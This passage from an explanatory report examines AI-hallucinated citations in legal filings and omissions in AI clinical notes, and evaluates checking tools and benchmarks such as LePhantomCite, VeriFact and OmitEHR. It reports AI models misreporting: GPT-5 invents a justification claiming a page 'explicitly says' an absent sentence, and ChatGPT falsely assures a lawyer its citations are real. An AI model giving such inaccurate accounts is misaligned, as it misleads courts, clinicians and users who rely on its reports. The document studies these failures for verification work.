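Divided responsibility doesn't fully explain these failures. Everyone in *Lacey* was short of time. Copeland had a trial due to start on the day the brief was due, and his assistant noticed before the second filing that the team had been working from several different drafts. Sullivan & Cromwell was filing an emergency motion. Hancock wrote and reviewed his declaration himself, so his errors didn't come from a misunderstanding between colleagues. Law firms also divide the work on nearly every filing, including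 those that turn out well, so a handful of failures can't show that dividing the work makes errors more likely.

The sworn statements in *Lacey* establish that at least two capable lawyers could have looked up the cases, and that neither did because each believed the other side of the partnership was handling it. If Copeland had noted beside each citation in his outline whether he had opened the decision, Vahedy would have known that he still had cases to check.

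### What the lawyers said and what the courts accepted

The lawyers and witnesses tended to say that nobody had meant to deceive. Provinzino accepted this about Hancock but still excluded his evidence. Wilner accepted the sworn accounts in *Lacey*, but he held that the two firms had together acted in a way "tantamount to bad faith". He may have been influenced most by their filing the brief a second time, after his warning, without mentioning AI. He struck the brief, denied Lacey's request for documents, and ordered the firms to pay $31,100. He called the affair a "collective debacle" and did not penalize any of the lawyers individually.

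The other explanation they gave was that the underlying point was correct. Lacey's lawyers told Wilner that their brief had misstated no law, and Hancock stood by every proposition in his declaration. Wilner thought this a weak defence, and Provinzino excluded the declaration without deciding whether it was true. A true proposition does less harm than a false one, but a court that can't rely on the citations must redo the research to find out whether the proposition is true.

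No court has examined Sullivan & Cromwell's claims that its policies are rigorous and that its other filings in the case contain no AI errors. In *Lacey*, the lawyers' first explanation also sounded complete, but the AI outline and the other errors came out only after an order for sworn declarations.

### The wider record

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court cases involving AI hallucinations, which Williams puts at more than 2,293 incidents. The database shows that the problem is common and extends well beyond people without lawyers. Large, long-established firms are still making such errors. Richards, Layton & Finger, for example, apologized to the Delaware Court of Chancery for AI errors in a filing, according to Law360's *Richards Layton Apologizes For AI Errors In Chancery Case*.

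The database can't show how often review fails. A fabrication enters it only if it survives the firm's own checks, someone then notices it, and a court document records it. Two invented scenarios lead to almost the same total:

| | Careful reviewers, alert courts | Careless reviewers, inattentive courts |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted drafts | 1,000,000 | 200,000 |
| Drafts with a fabrication (10%) | 100,000 | 20,000 |
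| Share caught before filing | 97% | 40% |
| Fabrications filed | 3,000 | 12,000 |
| Share noticed and recorded | 77% | 19% |
| Incidents in the database | 2,310 | 2,280 |

In the first scenario, reviewers do well, and fewer than 700 filings contain a fabrication that nobody has noticed. In the second, they miss most fabrications, and nearly 10,000 such filings remain in court records. Growth in the database is just as ambiguous, since it could come from more AI drafting, worse checking, or opponents who have learned to look for fabrications.

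Williams notes that existing studies of legal AI measure how often tools fail, but not how likely anyone is to catch the failure. To measure that for filed documents, researchers would have to look up every authority cited in a random sample of filings, whether or not anyone had complained. Comparing drafts with the versions lawyers filed would show how many errors review had removed, but firms keep those drafts private.

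## Software that checks legal citations and quotations

A database lookup would have exposed the two invented cases in *Lacey* before anyone filed the brief. Software can now look up every citation in a draft within minutes, and it is very good at detecting whether a case exists. Some products also search the cited opinion for each quotation. Some use a language model to check whether the opinion supports the sentence that cites it, but this check is much less reliable.

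### Lookup, text matching and agents

Free Law Project, the non-profit behind CourtListener, runs a free service for looking up legal citations. *Combat Hallucinations and Look Up Citations with our New API* (Lissner, 2024) introduced it as a safeguard against citations that chatbots invent. According to Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API*, the database now holds 18.1 million citations. The software finds each citation in up to about 50 pages of text, corrects unusual abbreviations and looks for a decision at that volume and page. It returns one match, several possible matches or none, and gives a separate warning if it doesn't recognize the reporter, as in "33 Umbrella 422".

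A citation lookup doesn't check the text of the opinion, so it finds only citations that don't exist and, if the tool compares names, citations that don't match the case name given. Free Law Project's service also skips statutes, journal articles and short forms such as "id."

Text matching searches the opinion for the words that the draft puts in quotation marks. It finds misquotations, but when a draft paraphrases the opinion, as the corrected *Leiske* brief does, there are no quoted words to search for.

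An agent is a language model that can use other software. To check a citation, it looks up the case, retrieves the opinion, searches it and judges whether it supports the sentence that cites it. In May 2026, Free Law Project connected its CourtListener database to Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, so lawyers can now ask Claude to verify citations against the database (O'Diah, 2026, *CourtListener is now available inside Claude*).

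| Error | Lookup | Text matching | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mismatched name | If it compares names | No | Yes |
| Wrong pincite | No | For quotations, if the copy has page numbers | Unreliably |
| Misquotation | No | Yes | Usually |
| Misstated holding | No | No | Often |

### What the makers claim and what outsiders have tested

Clearbrief is a Microsoft Word add-in that links each citation to its source and shows the source beside the draft. The company says it also scores how closely a sentence matches the language on the cited page and flags low and middling scores. In *Comparing deterministic AI to generative AI for cite-checking*, Schafer (2026) claims on the company's behalf that this kind of software "can't hallucinate". This is true in the sense that software that writes no text can't invent any. But a similarity score can still be wrong,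 because a sentence that reverses a holding may share nearly all its words with the original.

BriefCatch's RealityCheck first looks up the citation without AI, then uses AI to compare the quotation and the claim with the opinion, according to Above the Law's *New Tool Catches AI Hallucinations in Legal Briefs* (2026). BriefCatch claims in *RealityCheck* that the product identifies all five types of error, as well as dissents presented as the court's decision. Each citation gets one of four verdicts: Correct, Caution, Incorrect or Not Verifiable. BriefCatch has published a case study of a filing that a federal appeals court criticized in *Fletcher v. Experian*. The court had already identified the errors in that filing, so the study can't show how often the product misses errors or raises false alarms.

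Westlaw's Quick Check compares quotations with their sources and, according to Thomson Reuters' *CoCounsel Core Monthly Release Notes June 2025* (2025), can now also identify mischaracterizations of case law. Lexis's citator, Shepard's, dates from 1873, and LexisNexis (2025) announced improvements to it aimed at AI-generated research.

These claims all come from the software's makers. Neither BriefCatch's product pages nor Schafer's comparison gives a recall rate or a false alarm rate. Williams notes that the New York State Bar Association has acknowledged that legal AI lacks independent studies and benchmarks.

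LawDroid's CiteCheck AI, a simpler product, looks up citations in CourtListener. The journalist Bob Ambrogi tested it for LawNext's *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI* (2025) by uploading the filing from *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made invented citations notorious. The tool identified all the invented cases in about 50 seconds. It also caught the fake citations he had planted in one of his own old briefs. But it marked several real cases as invalid, some because they had only a Westlaw number and others because of abbreviations, such as "U.S. Dep't of Justice" where the database had "United States Department of Justice". Ambrogi preferred these false alarms to missed fakes.

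### The Princeton benchmark

The Princeton study by Liu and colleagues includes the most detailed independent test of agents. Their benchmark, LePhantomCite, has 1,300 short texts. The researchers took 1,000 from 245 federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had chatbots, and planted errors in half of those texts. They created non-existent citations by combining a made-up reporter with random numbers, wrong pincites by substituting an earlier page of the same decision, and misquotations by replacing one or two words with synonyms. The other 300 texts are statements, written by language models for an earlier study, of a case's main holding. The researchers checked these on Westlaw and found only 42 correct. In total, 1,107 of the benchmark's 4,499 citations contain an error.

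The agent keeps a list of the citations, quotations and holdings in the text and marks each as correct, false or pending. At each step it chooses one of eight actions, such as looking up a citation, searching an opinion or searching the web, then updates the list. It must finish within 30 steps.

On the 390 texts set aside for testing, GPT-5 found 58.2% of the errors without retrieval and 84.4% as an agent. Its precision was low both times, at 36.9% and 40.8%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, retrieval raised recall from 43.5% to 66.9% but cut precision from 25.3% to 16.9%. The researchers also tested Claude Code, a commercial agent, with the newer model Opus 4.8. The table compares the three agents:

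| | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, non-existent citations | 100% | 100% | 93.5% |
| Recall, mismatched names | 100% | 100% | 83.8% |
| Recall, wrong pincites | 52.8% | 18.9% | 3.6% |
| Recall, misquotations | 95.2% | 78.6% | 71.7% |
| Recall, misstated holdings | 83.2% | 60.3% | 66.4% |
| Recall, all errors | 84.4% | 66.9% | 62.8% |
| Precision | 40.8% | 16.9% | 76.1% |

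(The 3.6% looks like a misprint, but it is consistent with Claude Code's overall recall.)

The perfect scores for non-existent citations slightly overstate how well the software would do in practice, because a citation to a made-up reporter is easy to detect, while a chatbot usually invents a case in a real one. The planted misquotations, however, are probably harder to spot than most real ones.

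GPT-5 took an average of 15.3 steps per text. A typical text cited only two cases, but the average was 3.5 citations, so GPT-5 took more than four steps per citation. At that rate, a brief with 100 citations would take over 400 steps. GPT-5 reached the 30-step limit on 29.5% of the texts, and in about half of them it reran earlier searches.

The agents also lacked access to commercial databases, and about one in five of the opinions they retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. The test included 132 genuine citations that CourtListener couldn't match. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of these as false, GPT-5 25% and Claude Code 11%. GPT-5 confirmed 40 of the 132 by other means. In one text, it found a federal court document that cited the same unpublished 2006 case. Such a citation is good evidence that an old case exists but weaker evidence for a recent one, since invented cases now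 appear in court documents. Claude Code tried to find the opinion by its content, which can confirm that the case exists but not that the Westlaw number is right.

The GPT-5 agent also found more than ten mistakes that the lawyers themselves had made, such as "Fuentes v. Shervin" for *Fuentes v. Shevin*.

### Giving the model the right page

Liu and colleagues attribute the poor results on pincites to missing page numbers, but that is only part of the problem. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) gave models the text of the cited page, so they didn't need page numbers. He took real citations from court opinions and briefs and changed either the case or only the page. Across 14 models and settings, recall was 93% to 100% when the citation pointed to an unrelated case. When only the page was wrong, recall fell to 37% to 61% for court opinions and 52% to 83% for briefs.

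The models tended to accept a page on the right subject even if it didn't support the point. In one example, the brief quoted a decision as saying that courts must analyse statements in context, but the page Verma supplied described competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and wrote that the page "explicitly says" a sentence that isn't there. About two thirds of the misses he examined included an invented justification like this. When GPT-5 accepted a wrong page and the draft contained a quotation, the quoted words were absent from the page 92% of the time. Simple text matching would have caught those errors, so a good tool should run it before asking a language model to judge the citation.

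Verma also tried a stricter prompt, which told the models to look for the quoted words and not to accept a page just because it was on topic. Recall rose for every model, but so did false alarms. He concludes that the prompt made the models more likely to flag problems but no better at picking out the real ones. That seems too pessimistic for Claude Opus 4.6, whose recall on briefs rose from 54.0% to 77.3% while its false alarm rate rose only from 5.4% to 7.1%.

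Models do better when they have the whole opinion and a short claim to check against it. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, gave seven models recent decisions of New York's highest court, along with 3,396 claims that the decisions supported, contradicted or didn't address. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, was right 97% of the time. The seven models together accepted 4.3% of the contradicted claims as supported, but 15.4% of the claims that the decision didn't address. Missing support is harder to detect than a contradiction because there is no passage to find, as with an omission in a clinical note.

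Gemini 3 Flash's score may be too high because the model appears to have written the claims as well. The researchers also labelled some claims more strictly than a lawyer would. For example, one decision upheld a conviction under a numbered section of New York's traffic law. That section defines the offence of leaving the scene of an accident with injuries, but the decision gave only the section number, so the researchers counted it as an error to accept a claim that the case involved that offence. Models newer than those in these three studies may do better.

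### How many warnings are false

About 25% of the citations in LePhantomCite are wrong, far more than in a careful brief. Precision depends on that share, so the published figures don't carry over to normal use. The false alarm rate carries over better, and the study's definitions of recall and precision allow a rough estimate. For the GPT-5 agent:

- errors found: 1,107 × 0.844 ≈ 934
- all warnings: 934 / 0.408 ≈ 2,290
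- false warnings: 2,290 − 934 = 1,356
- false alarm rate: 1,356 / (4,499 − 1,107) ≈ 40%

This calculation assumes that the test texts have the same mix of errors as the whole benchmark and that each warning concerns a different citation. If the agent flagged several passages attached to one citation, the true rate per citation is lower. The same calculation gives about 6.4% for Claude Code.

Now suppose ten careful briefs contain 1,000 citations, and 20 of them (2%) are wrong. The last row is based on Verma's results for briefs with the stricter prompt, counting all 20 errors as wrong pages.

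| Checker | Errors found | False warnings | Share of warnings that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 agent | 17 | 392 | 96% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 13 | 63 | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, given the page | 15 | 70 | 82% |

If 20 of 1,000 citations contain errors, a checker with 80% recall would find 16 of them. For at least half of its warnings to be correct, it could raise no more than 16 false alarms among the 980 correct citations, a false alarm rate of about 1.6%.

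A checker can still be useful when a high share of its warnings are false. Claude Code would flag about eight citations in each 100-citation brief, and opening eight cases is much less work than opening 100. The GPT-5 agent would flag about 41, which saves less work and may lead the lawyer to dismiss warnings without reading them.

### How the checks fail in use

Unpublished decisions cause many of the false alarms. Ambrogi got the same message for his invented citations as for real cases whose only citation was a Westlaw number. A lawyer who learns to ignore that message would also ignore it for the false *Tinch* citation in *Bevins*, which had a Westlaw number too. RealityCheck's "Not Verifiable" verdict is a better label for a case the software couldn't find. *Fighting Hallucinations*, Black's guide to these products for lawyers, recommends finding out which case-law databases a tool relies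 on before buying it.

A lawyer can also overestimate what a passing result means. CiteCheck AI marks a citation green and "valid" when it finds the case in CourtListener. The citation to *Dunmore* in the tenant's brief from the earlier example would pass, although the *Dunmore* court rejected the argument that the brief attributed to it.

Asking the drafting model whether its citations are real doesn't verify them if it answers from memory. Lissner recalls that a lawyer who had filed ChatGPT's citations asked it whether it had made anything up, and it answered that it hadn't. The same model can do better if it retrieves the opinion, but even then, asking for the exact supporting passage and searching for those words in the opinion is safer than relying on the model's explanation.

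Even a perfect citation checker would miss the 2021 notice statute in the tenant's case, because each of the three methods starts from a citation in the draft. Westlaw's Quick Check partly addresses this by also suggesting relevant cases that a brief doesn't cite, according to Squillante in *Quick Check brings more AI firepower to your workflow*. How often it misses a controlling case is unknown, so the lawyer still has to search from the legal question. Williams names Quick Check as an example of adequate tool support for citation checking. It is adequate for confirming that cases exist, but the evidence doesn't yet show that it is adequate for checking whether they support the draft's claims or for finding missing authority.

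### What a clean report entitles a lawyer to believe

If a citation lookup finds no errors, a lawyer can conclude only that the cited cases exist and, if the tool compares names, that each citation leads to the case it names. If a text-matching tool also finds the quotations, the lawyer can conclude that the quoted words appear in the opinion, but not that they express the court's own view.

An agent's report justifies more confidence in a brief, but the agent can miss errors. Suppose a brief has 100 citations, each with an independent 2% chance of being wrong. The chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. A lawyer then runs an agent with Claude Code's recall of 62.8% and corrects every real error it flags. Each citation now has a 2% × 37.2%, or 0.74%, chance of having an error the agent missed, so the chance that at least one error remains in the brief is 1 − 0.9926¹⁰⁰,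 or about 52%.

The remaining errors would mostly be wrong pincites and misstated holdings, which a lawyer can find only by reading the cited pages. Courts may require lawyers to do that reading anyway. Schafer describes a recent disciplinary order in which the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, treated a lawyer's signature on a brief as a statement that he had personally reviewed the authorities it cited.

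## Software that checks clinical drafts

Statements in a clinical note come without citations, so software that checks one must first find the relevant passage in the patient's record or the transcript, then judge whether that passage supports the statement. Language models do this support check fairly well. They are much worse at the coverage check, which looks for omissions, although changing the method helps.

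### How VeriFact checks a summary

Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, describe a system from Stanford that compares a hospital summary with the patient's own record. It works in four steps:

1. A language model splits the summary into short statements that each make one claim.
2. The same model splits every note in the record into facts and stores them in a searchable database.
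3. For each statement, the software searches the database by meaning and by wording, and keeps up to 50 of the most relevant facts.
4. The model compares the statement with those facts, labels it "supported", "not supported" or "not addressed", and gives a reason.

In the paper's example, VeriFact split a summary about a man with an infected bile duct into 30 statements and marked 27 of them as supported. According to the summary, doctors had intubated him because of worsening septic shock, but the nursing notes recorded that it was for a procedure, so VeriFact marked the summary's statement as not supported. It marked a statement about his vomiting as not addressed because none of the facts it had retrieved mentioned vomiting.

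The splitting step can introduce errors. One summary listed several tests and said they had found no heart, lung or eye-socket disease. The model turned this into a claim that a heart ultrasound had shown no infection around the eye, which that scan can't show.

### What 93.2% agreement means

The researchers tested VeriFact on about 13,000 statements from summaries of 100 patients' hospital stays. Each patient had one summary by a clinician and one by a language model. Three clinicians labelled every statement, and the majority verdict became the reference answer. In the published version of the study, VeriFact agreed with the reference answers 93.2% of the time, while clinicians agreed with each other at most 88.5% of the time, according to HLTH's *Stanford’s VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026).

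The clinicians' score of 88.5% compares individual clinicians with each other, while VeriFact's score compares it with a majority verdict, which reduces the effect of individual mistakes. VeriFact's higher score therefore doesn't show that it is better than a clinician. In the 2025 version, VeriFact's best score was 92.7% on whole sentences and 88.8% on single claims. The clinicians' score was for single claims, so the two scored about the same on that task.

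Agreement is also a poor measure of how many errors VeriFact catches, because most statements are correct. If 90% of them were supported, as in the example, a program that approved everything would score 90%. The clinicians themselves often disagreed about errors. Their agreement fell to 34% on the AI-written claims that at least one of them had marked as not supported.

In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues at Duke University found that many of the warnings from such a system can be false. They used a modified VeriFact to check the output of Scout, a tool for searching patient records, and it reported few errors. They then checked every claim for five patients by hand and found that the record supported most of the claims the software had flagged. As Scout's developers, they had an interest in finding the warnings false, but legal citation checkers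 also raise many false alarms. A reviewer should therefore check the record before deleting a flagged sentence.

VeriFact also treats the record as correct and complete. If someone copied an old mistake from note to note, VeriFact will count it as supported. If a doctor adds something the patient said at the bedside, VeriFact may flag it because no earlier note contains it. The clinicians' own summaries drew on information missing from the test records. On those summaries, VeriFact agreed with the reference answers only about 79% of the time, even when it just had to separate supported statements from the rest.

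Like any check of whether a draft's statements are supported, VeriFact can't find omissions. In the notes to their dataset, *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026), its researchers declare no conflicts of interest and list Stanford, the US National Institutes of Health and an anaesthesia research foundation as funders.

### Why language models overlook deletions

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) measured how well language models notice text missing from non-medical documents. As Fox and colleagues describe it, the test gave models both an original document and an edited copy. The models scored 86.2% to 99.5% on F1 (which combines recall and precision) when the edit had added text, but their scores fell by an average of 56.9% when it had deleted text.

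Fu and colleagues trace the problem to *attention*, the mechanism by which a language model relates words to each other. For each word it processes, the model compares a numerical query with a numerical key for each of the other words, and draws most on the words whose keys match best. Deleted text has no keys, so the model can't match it as it would an added sentence. When the researchers marked each deletion with a placeholder, the models regained much of their lost performance.

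Placeholders can't help check a real note, because inserting one requires already knowing where the omission is. Omissions are also likely to be harder to find in clinical notes than in the AbsenceBench documents, because a note paraphrases the consultation and leaves most of it out on purpose.

### Notes with one known gap

Fox and colleagues tested whether an *LLM judge*, a second language model asked to find errors in a draft, can detect omissions in clinical notes. They needed notes that were complete except for one known fact, and made them as follows:

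1. A model listed the facts that a transcript established, without seeing any note. Further model calls audited the list.
2. The researchers used the list to correct a note of the same consultation, which gave them a complete version.
3. They deleted one named fact, and models from different companies confirmed that it was gone and that the note still read naturally.

To check the first step, the researchers had the model list the facts in consultations they had scripted themselves. It recovered 646 of the 650 facts on the human-written lists.

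The main test used 293 notes with an omission, 202 with an added or altered fact, and 112 complete notes. Because some facts appeared more than once in a note, the researchers also recorded how much of each deleted fact remained. Nothing remained in 150 notes, a fragment remained in 86, and the other 57 still contained the full fact elsewhere.

### Eight designs for a judge

The eight judges used the same model and differed in three ways. Some checked only whether the transcript supported the note, while others also checked whether the note left out anything important. Each judge gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and did so either once or eight times, with the eight results combined.

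The two "paired score" columns show how often a judge rated the flawed note below the complete version of the same note, with ties counting half. Guessing would score 0.50. The last two columns show how often the judge flagged a note when it saw only that version, as it would in a clinic.

| What it checks | Answer | Times asked | Paired score, added or altered facts | Paired score, omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
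|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Yes/no | 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support | Yes/no | 8 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Support | Score | 1 | 0.91 | 0.55 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Support | Score | 8 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Support and completeness | Score | 1 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
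| Support and completeness | Score | 8 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

The judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered facts but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. When asked for a yes-or-no verdict on completeness, the judge flagged far more notes with omissions. But it also flagged nearly a third of the complete notes, so it was not much better at telling the two apart.

Rewording the prompt didn't solve the problem either. The researchers work at Composo, which sells software for evaluating AI. One of the company's judges had a prompt that said omissions were not errors. With that line, the judge flagged 16.4% of the notes with omissions. Deleting the line lowered the figure to 13.1%, and adding an instruction to report omissions raised it to 25.6%. All three versions flagged 12.1% of complete notes. The researchers also used a program that rewrites prompts and keeps the better ones, but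 the improvements disappeared on new notes. Repeated voting helped less than any other change to the design.

These results are partly due to the settings, which made the judges answer without reasoning first. On a subset of the notes, letting one judge reason raised its paired score on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67. A judge based on Google's Gemini was also weak at detecting omissions, but one design flagged about 20% of the notes with omissions and under 4% of the complete ones. Better models may therefore make a simple judge more useful. However, reasoning also improved scores on added and altered facts, so it didn't close the gap between those errors and omissions.

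### Turning an absence into a list of checks

Fox and colleagues built two checkers that replace the general question "Is anything missing?" with a list of specific ones, such as "Does the note record the clindamycin allergy?" The general question gives a model nothing specific to look for.

The first is a pipeline in which a model lists the important facts in the transcript without access to the note. Another step removes weak or duplicate items and grades the rest by severity, which leaves about 38 facts. The model then searches the note for each one. If any fact graded critical is absent, the pipeline flags the note and names the missing fact. It flagged 24.6% of the notes that had an omission and 2.7% of the complete notes, and it cost about 45 cents per note.

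The second checker uses a single prompt produced by the prompt-rewriting program. It instructs the model to list the transcript's facts, look for each in the note, and score the note out of 10. The prompt had worked poorly when the model couldn't reason before answering. When the model could, and the checker flagged any note that at least two of three runs scored below 10, it caught 36.9% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones. A call costs about 5 cents, but the flag is only a low score, so the doctor has to find the missing fact.

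Both checkers did better on omissions graded critical. The pipeline caught 39.7% of those and the single prompt 58.9%.

How the pipeline combines its answers greatly affects how many omissions it catches. If it averages them, one missing fact out of 38 hardly changes the result. Complete notes covered 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission covered 92.9%. On a subset of the notes, flagging those with a low average caught 7.6% of the omissions, while flagging any missing critical fact caught 20.6% with the same number of false alarms.

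Attention seems to explain only part of the weakness. When the researchers gave an ordinary judge model the list of facts but still asked for one overall score, it improved only a little and gave 198 notes just four different scores. The single score didn't show which facts were missing.

The pipeline may have an unfair advantage, because the researchers used a similar list of facts to build the test. But another list-based checker, with different prompts and a different model making the list, ranked pairs of notes about as well as the pipeline. The researchers also picked ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, and a physician who didn't know which was which sided with the pipeline every time. This is weaker support, because the physician was one of the study's authors.

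When a fact was left out of one place but remained elsewhere in the note, the pipeline caught none of the 57 omissions and the single prompt caught four. These omissions can still matter because the remaining mention was usually under a different heading, so a colleague who reads only the examination section could miss a finding that appears only in the diagnosis.

Like any coverage check, the pipeline is also poor at detecting fabrications, so a clinic that used it would need a separate support check.

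### What the flags mean for 100 notes

Suppose that 15 of 100 notes have an important omission, close to the 15.4% that Fox and colleagues found in their census of scribe errors. With the pipeline's rates:

- omissions correctly flagged: 15 × 0.246 ≈ 4
- complete notes wrongly flagged: 85 × 0.027 ≈ 2
- omissions still missed: 15 − 4 = 11

The doctor gets six warnings, and four are right. Among the 94 notes without a warning, 11 still have an omission. A note that passes therefore has about a 12% chance of an omission, down from 15% before the check.

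The rates changed when the researchers ran both checkers on 261 notes from the commercial scribes in the census. In 87 of these the census had verified an omission, and in the other 174 it had verified no errors. Real notes leave out more facts than the test notes did, so both checkers flagged far more of them. The researchers then reset the single prompt's threshold to suit real notes. The table applies each set of rates to the same 100 notes:

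| Checker and notes used to measure it | Correct flags | False flags | Omissions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline, test notes | 4 | 2 | 11 |
| Single prompt, test notes | 6 | 5 | 9 |
| Pipeline, real notes | 8 | 19 | 7 |
| Single prompt, real notes | 13 | 38 | 2 |
| Single prompt, real notes, threshold reset | 5 | 4 | 10 |

Some of the flags counted as false on real notes may be correct, because the census used a strict standard and rejected most suspected omissions. Even so, a clinic can't rely on a vendor's published rates. It would have to test the checker on its own notes and use the results to set the threshold.

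Fox and colleagues designed the pipeline they recommend, and their company sells this kind of software. But they published the test notes, prompts and benchmark results so others can check their work, and they reported that their own production judge performed badly.

### OmitEHR: learning from past summaries

Listing every important fact is manageable for a ten-minute consultation but takes much more work for a hospital stay with hundreds of sentences of notes. OmitEHR, a system by Lin and colleagues, learns from past summaries which sentences clinicians tend to include.

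OmitEHR builds on two earlier systems. According to Lin and colleagues, MED-OMIT lists the facts in a conversation, finds those missing from the note, and weights each by how much it affects a simulated list of possible diagnoses. CARE uses a language model to score every sentence in the record for importance and for whether the summary covers it. OmitEHR also assesses importance and coverage, but uses a smaller, cheaper model to assess importance.

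To train that model, the researchers took summaries that clinicians had written before language models were in wide use. GPT-5 mini labelled each sentence in the patient's notes as absent from the clinician's summary (0), indirectly reflected in it (1) or directly stated (2). The smaller model learned to predict which sentences would get a 1 or a 2. For a new AI-written summary, OmitEHR finds candidate omissions with this formula:

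candidates = TopK(*S*; *f*<sub>sal</sub>) ∩ {*s* ∈ *S* : *f*<sub>cov</sub>(*s*, *B*) = 0}

*S* is the set of sentences in the record, and *B* is the AI-written summary. *f*<sub>sal</sub> gives the probability that a clinician would include a sentence, and TopK keeps the *K* sentences with the highest probabilities. *f*<sub>cov</sub> is a language model's label for how well the summary covers a sentence, on the same scale from 0 to 2. A candidate omission is a sentence that a clinician would probably have included but that the summary doesn't reflect at all.

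OmitEHR sends at most *K* sentences to the language model, and the researchers set *K* to 100. Checking one summary took 17.7 seconds and cost $0.03 with GPT-5 mini, or 19.5 seconds and $0.13 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Having a language model score every sentence for importance instead took about 1.6 times as long and cost around six times as much. That gap grows with the length of the record, because OmitEHR's limit stays the same.

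The limit of 100 also means that OmitEHR never checks many relevant sentences. In tests on 750 hospital stays, the top 100 contained on average only 52% of the sentences that the clinician's summary reflected. Raising *K* to 200 increased this to 76%, but would roughly double the number of coverage checks.

### How often two clinicians agreed

For each of 25 AI-written summaries, two clinicians reviewed OmitEHR's ten highest-ranked candidates and ten from a system that used GPT-5 mini to judge importance. The clinicians did not know which system had produced each candidate.

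| Verdict on 250 candidates | OmitEHR | GPT-5 mini judging importance |
|---|---|---|
| Both called it a meaningful omission | 71 | 17 |
| Only one did | 70 | 66 |
| Neither did | 109 | 167 |

On average, at least one of two clinicians confirmed 5.6 of OmitEHR's ten candidate omissions per summary, and both confirmed 2.8. The clinicians disagreed on 28% of the candidates, and their agreement was moderate (kappa = 0.43). The headline figure of 5.6 counts all of these disagreements as omissions.

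The review shows that OmitEHR finds real omissions, but not what share of all omissions it finds. To measure its recall, the clinicians would have had to read every record in full. The researchers also included no decoys, such as unimportant sentences or facts the summary already covered. Each candidate came with an AI-written explanation of its background, and without decoys nobody can tell how readily the clinicians would have accepted any sentence presented that way.

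The researchers all work at Stanford, which uses its own tool, ChatEHR, to summarize patient records. One of them, Nigam Shah, co-wrote an account of ChatEHR's deployment and also worked on VeriFact and CARE. The team therefore has a stake in tools of this kind, and the three checkers aren't fully independent. The OmitEHR code is public, so another hospital could repeat the test on its own records.

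### Who decides what is important

Every coverage check depends on someone's judgment of importance. In the Fox pipeline, a language model judges importance using a written rubric. The physician author graded ten of the facts that had triggered a flag and called only one critical at first and six after considering more context, but thought all ten mattered clinically. Changing which grades trigger a flag has a large effect. If the pipeline also flagged missing facts from the next grade down, it would catch 59% of the notes with omissions but also flag 36% of the complete ones.

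MED-OMIT measures an omission by its effect on diagnosis, so it can underrate facts that matter mainly for treatment. A penicillin allergy, for example, rarely changes the diagnosis, but it can change which treatment is safe.

The argument for OmitEHR's standard is that past summaries record what clinicians chose to include when they were responsible for the patient. The two reviewers also confirmed more of OmitEHR's suggestions than of GPT-5 mini's. But clinicians leave out important facts too. Fox and colleagues used language models to compare 98 clinician-written notes with their transcripts, applying a demanding standard, and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. Missing facts were the most common kind. The notes described consultations rather than hospital stays, but clinicians could well make similar omissions in hospital summaries. If doctors at a hospital rarely mention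 that a patient lives alone, OmitEHR will learn to rank that fact low.

Retraining could make this worse. Once most summaries begin as AI drafts, a model trained on them would learn partly from earlier AI systems' omissions. Summaries written before then avoid the problem but become less useful as treatments change.

Past practice is a reasonable guide to which of several hundred sentences a doctor should see first, but a poor guide to what a summary can safely leave out. For allergies, medication changes and pending test results, a hospital should write its own list and have the software look for every item, even if past summaries rarely mentioned it.

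## How long checking takes and how to spend limited time

Checking software still leaves a person with warnings to look into and sources to read. That work uses up some of the time the AI draft was meant to save:

time saved = writing time avoided − (reading + support check + coverage check + correction)

Suppose a doctor takes six minutes to write a note. With an AI draft, the doctor spends one minute reading, two minutes on the support check, one minute on the coverage check and one minute on corrections. That totals five minutes, so the draft saves one minute. A doctor who skips both checks saves four minutes. A study can therefore report a large saving because the tool is good or because the doctors barely checked its drafts.

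### What editing time measures

In *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes*, Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues (2026) timed the edits that 1,295 clinicians made to AI drafts at Capio, a healthcare provider in Sweden. The median was 93 seconds per note, and the mean was 226 seconds because some notes stayed open for hours. Editing got no faster with experience. The median was 84.0 seconds in a user's first two months and 84.5 seconds afterwards. The clinicians had about five hours of training first, so they may have reached full speed before the timing began.

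The timer ran from the first edit to the last, so it included breaks between edits but left out any reading before the first edit and any corrections the clinician made later in the record system. A clinician who compared a draft with the transcript for four minutes and then changed one word would log almost no time, while one who fixed a typo, saw a patient and then fixed a second typo might log 20 minutes.

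Another 138,196 notes, 37% of the total, had no recorded edit, and the researchers left them out of the 93-second median. Clinicians may have accepted these notes unchanged, edited them in the record system or discarded them. Even for an accepted note, the data can't show whether anyone read it.

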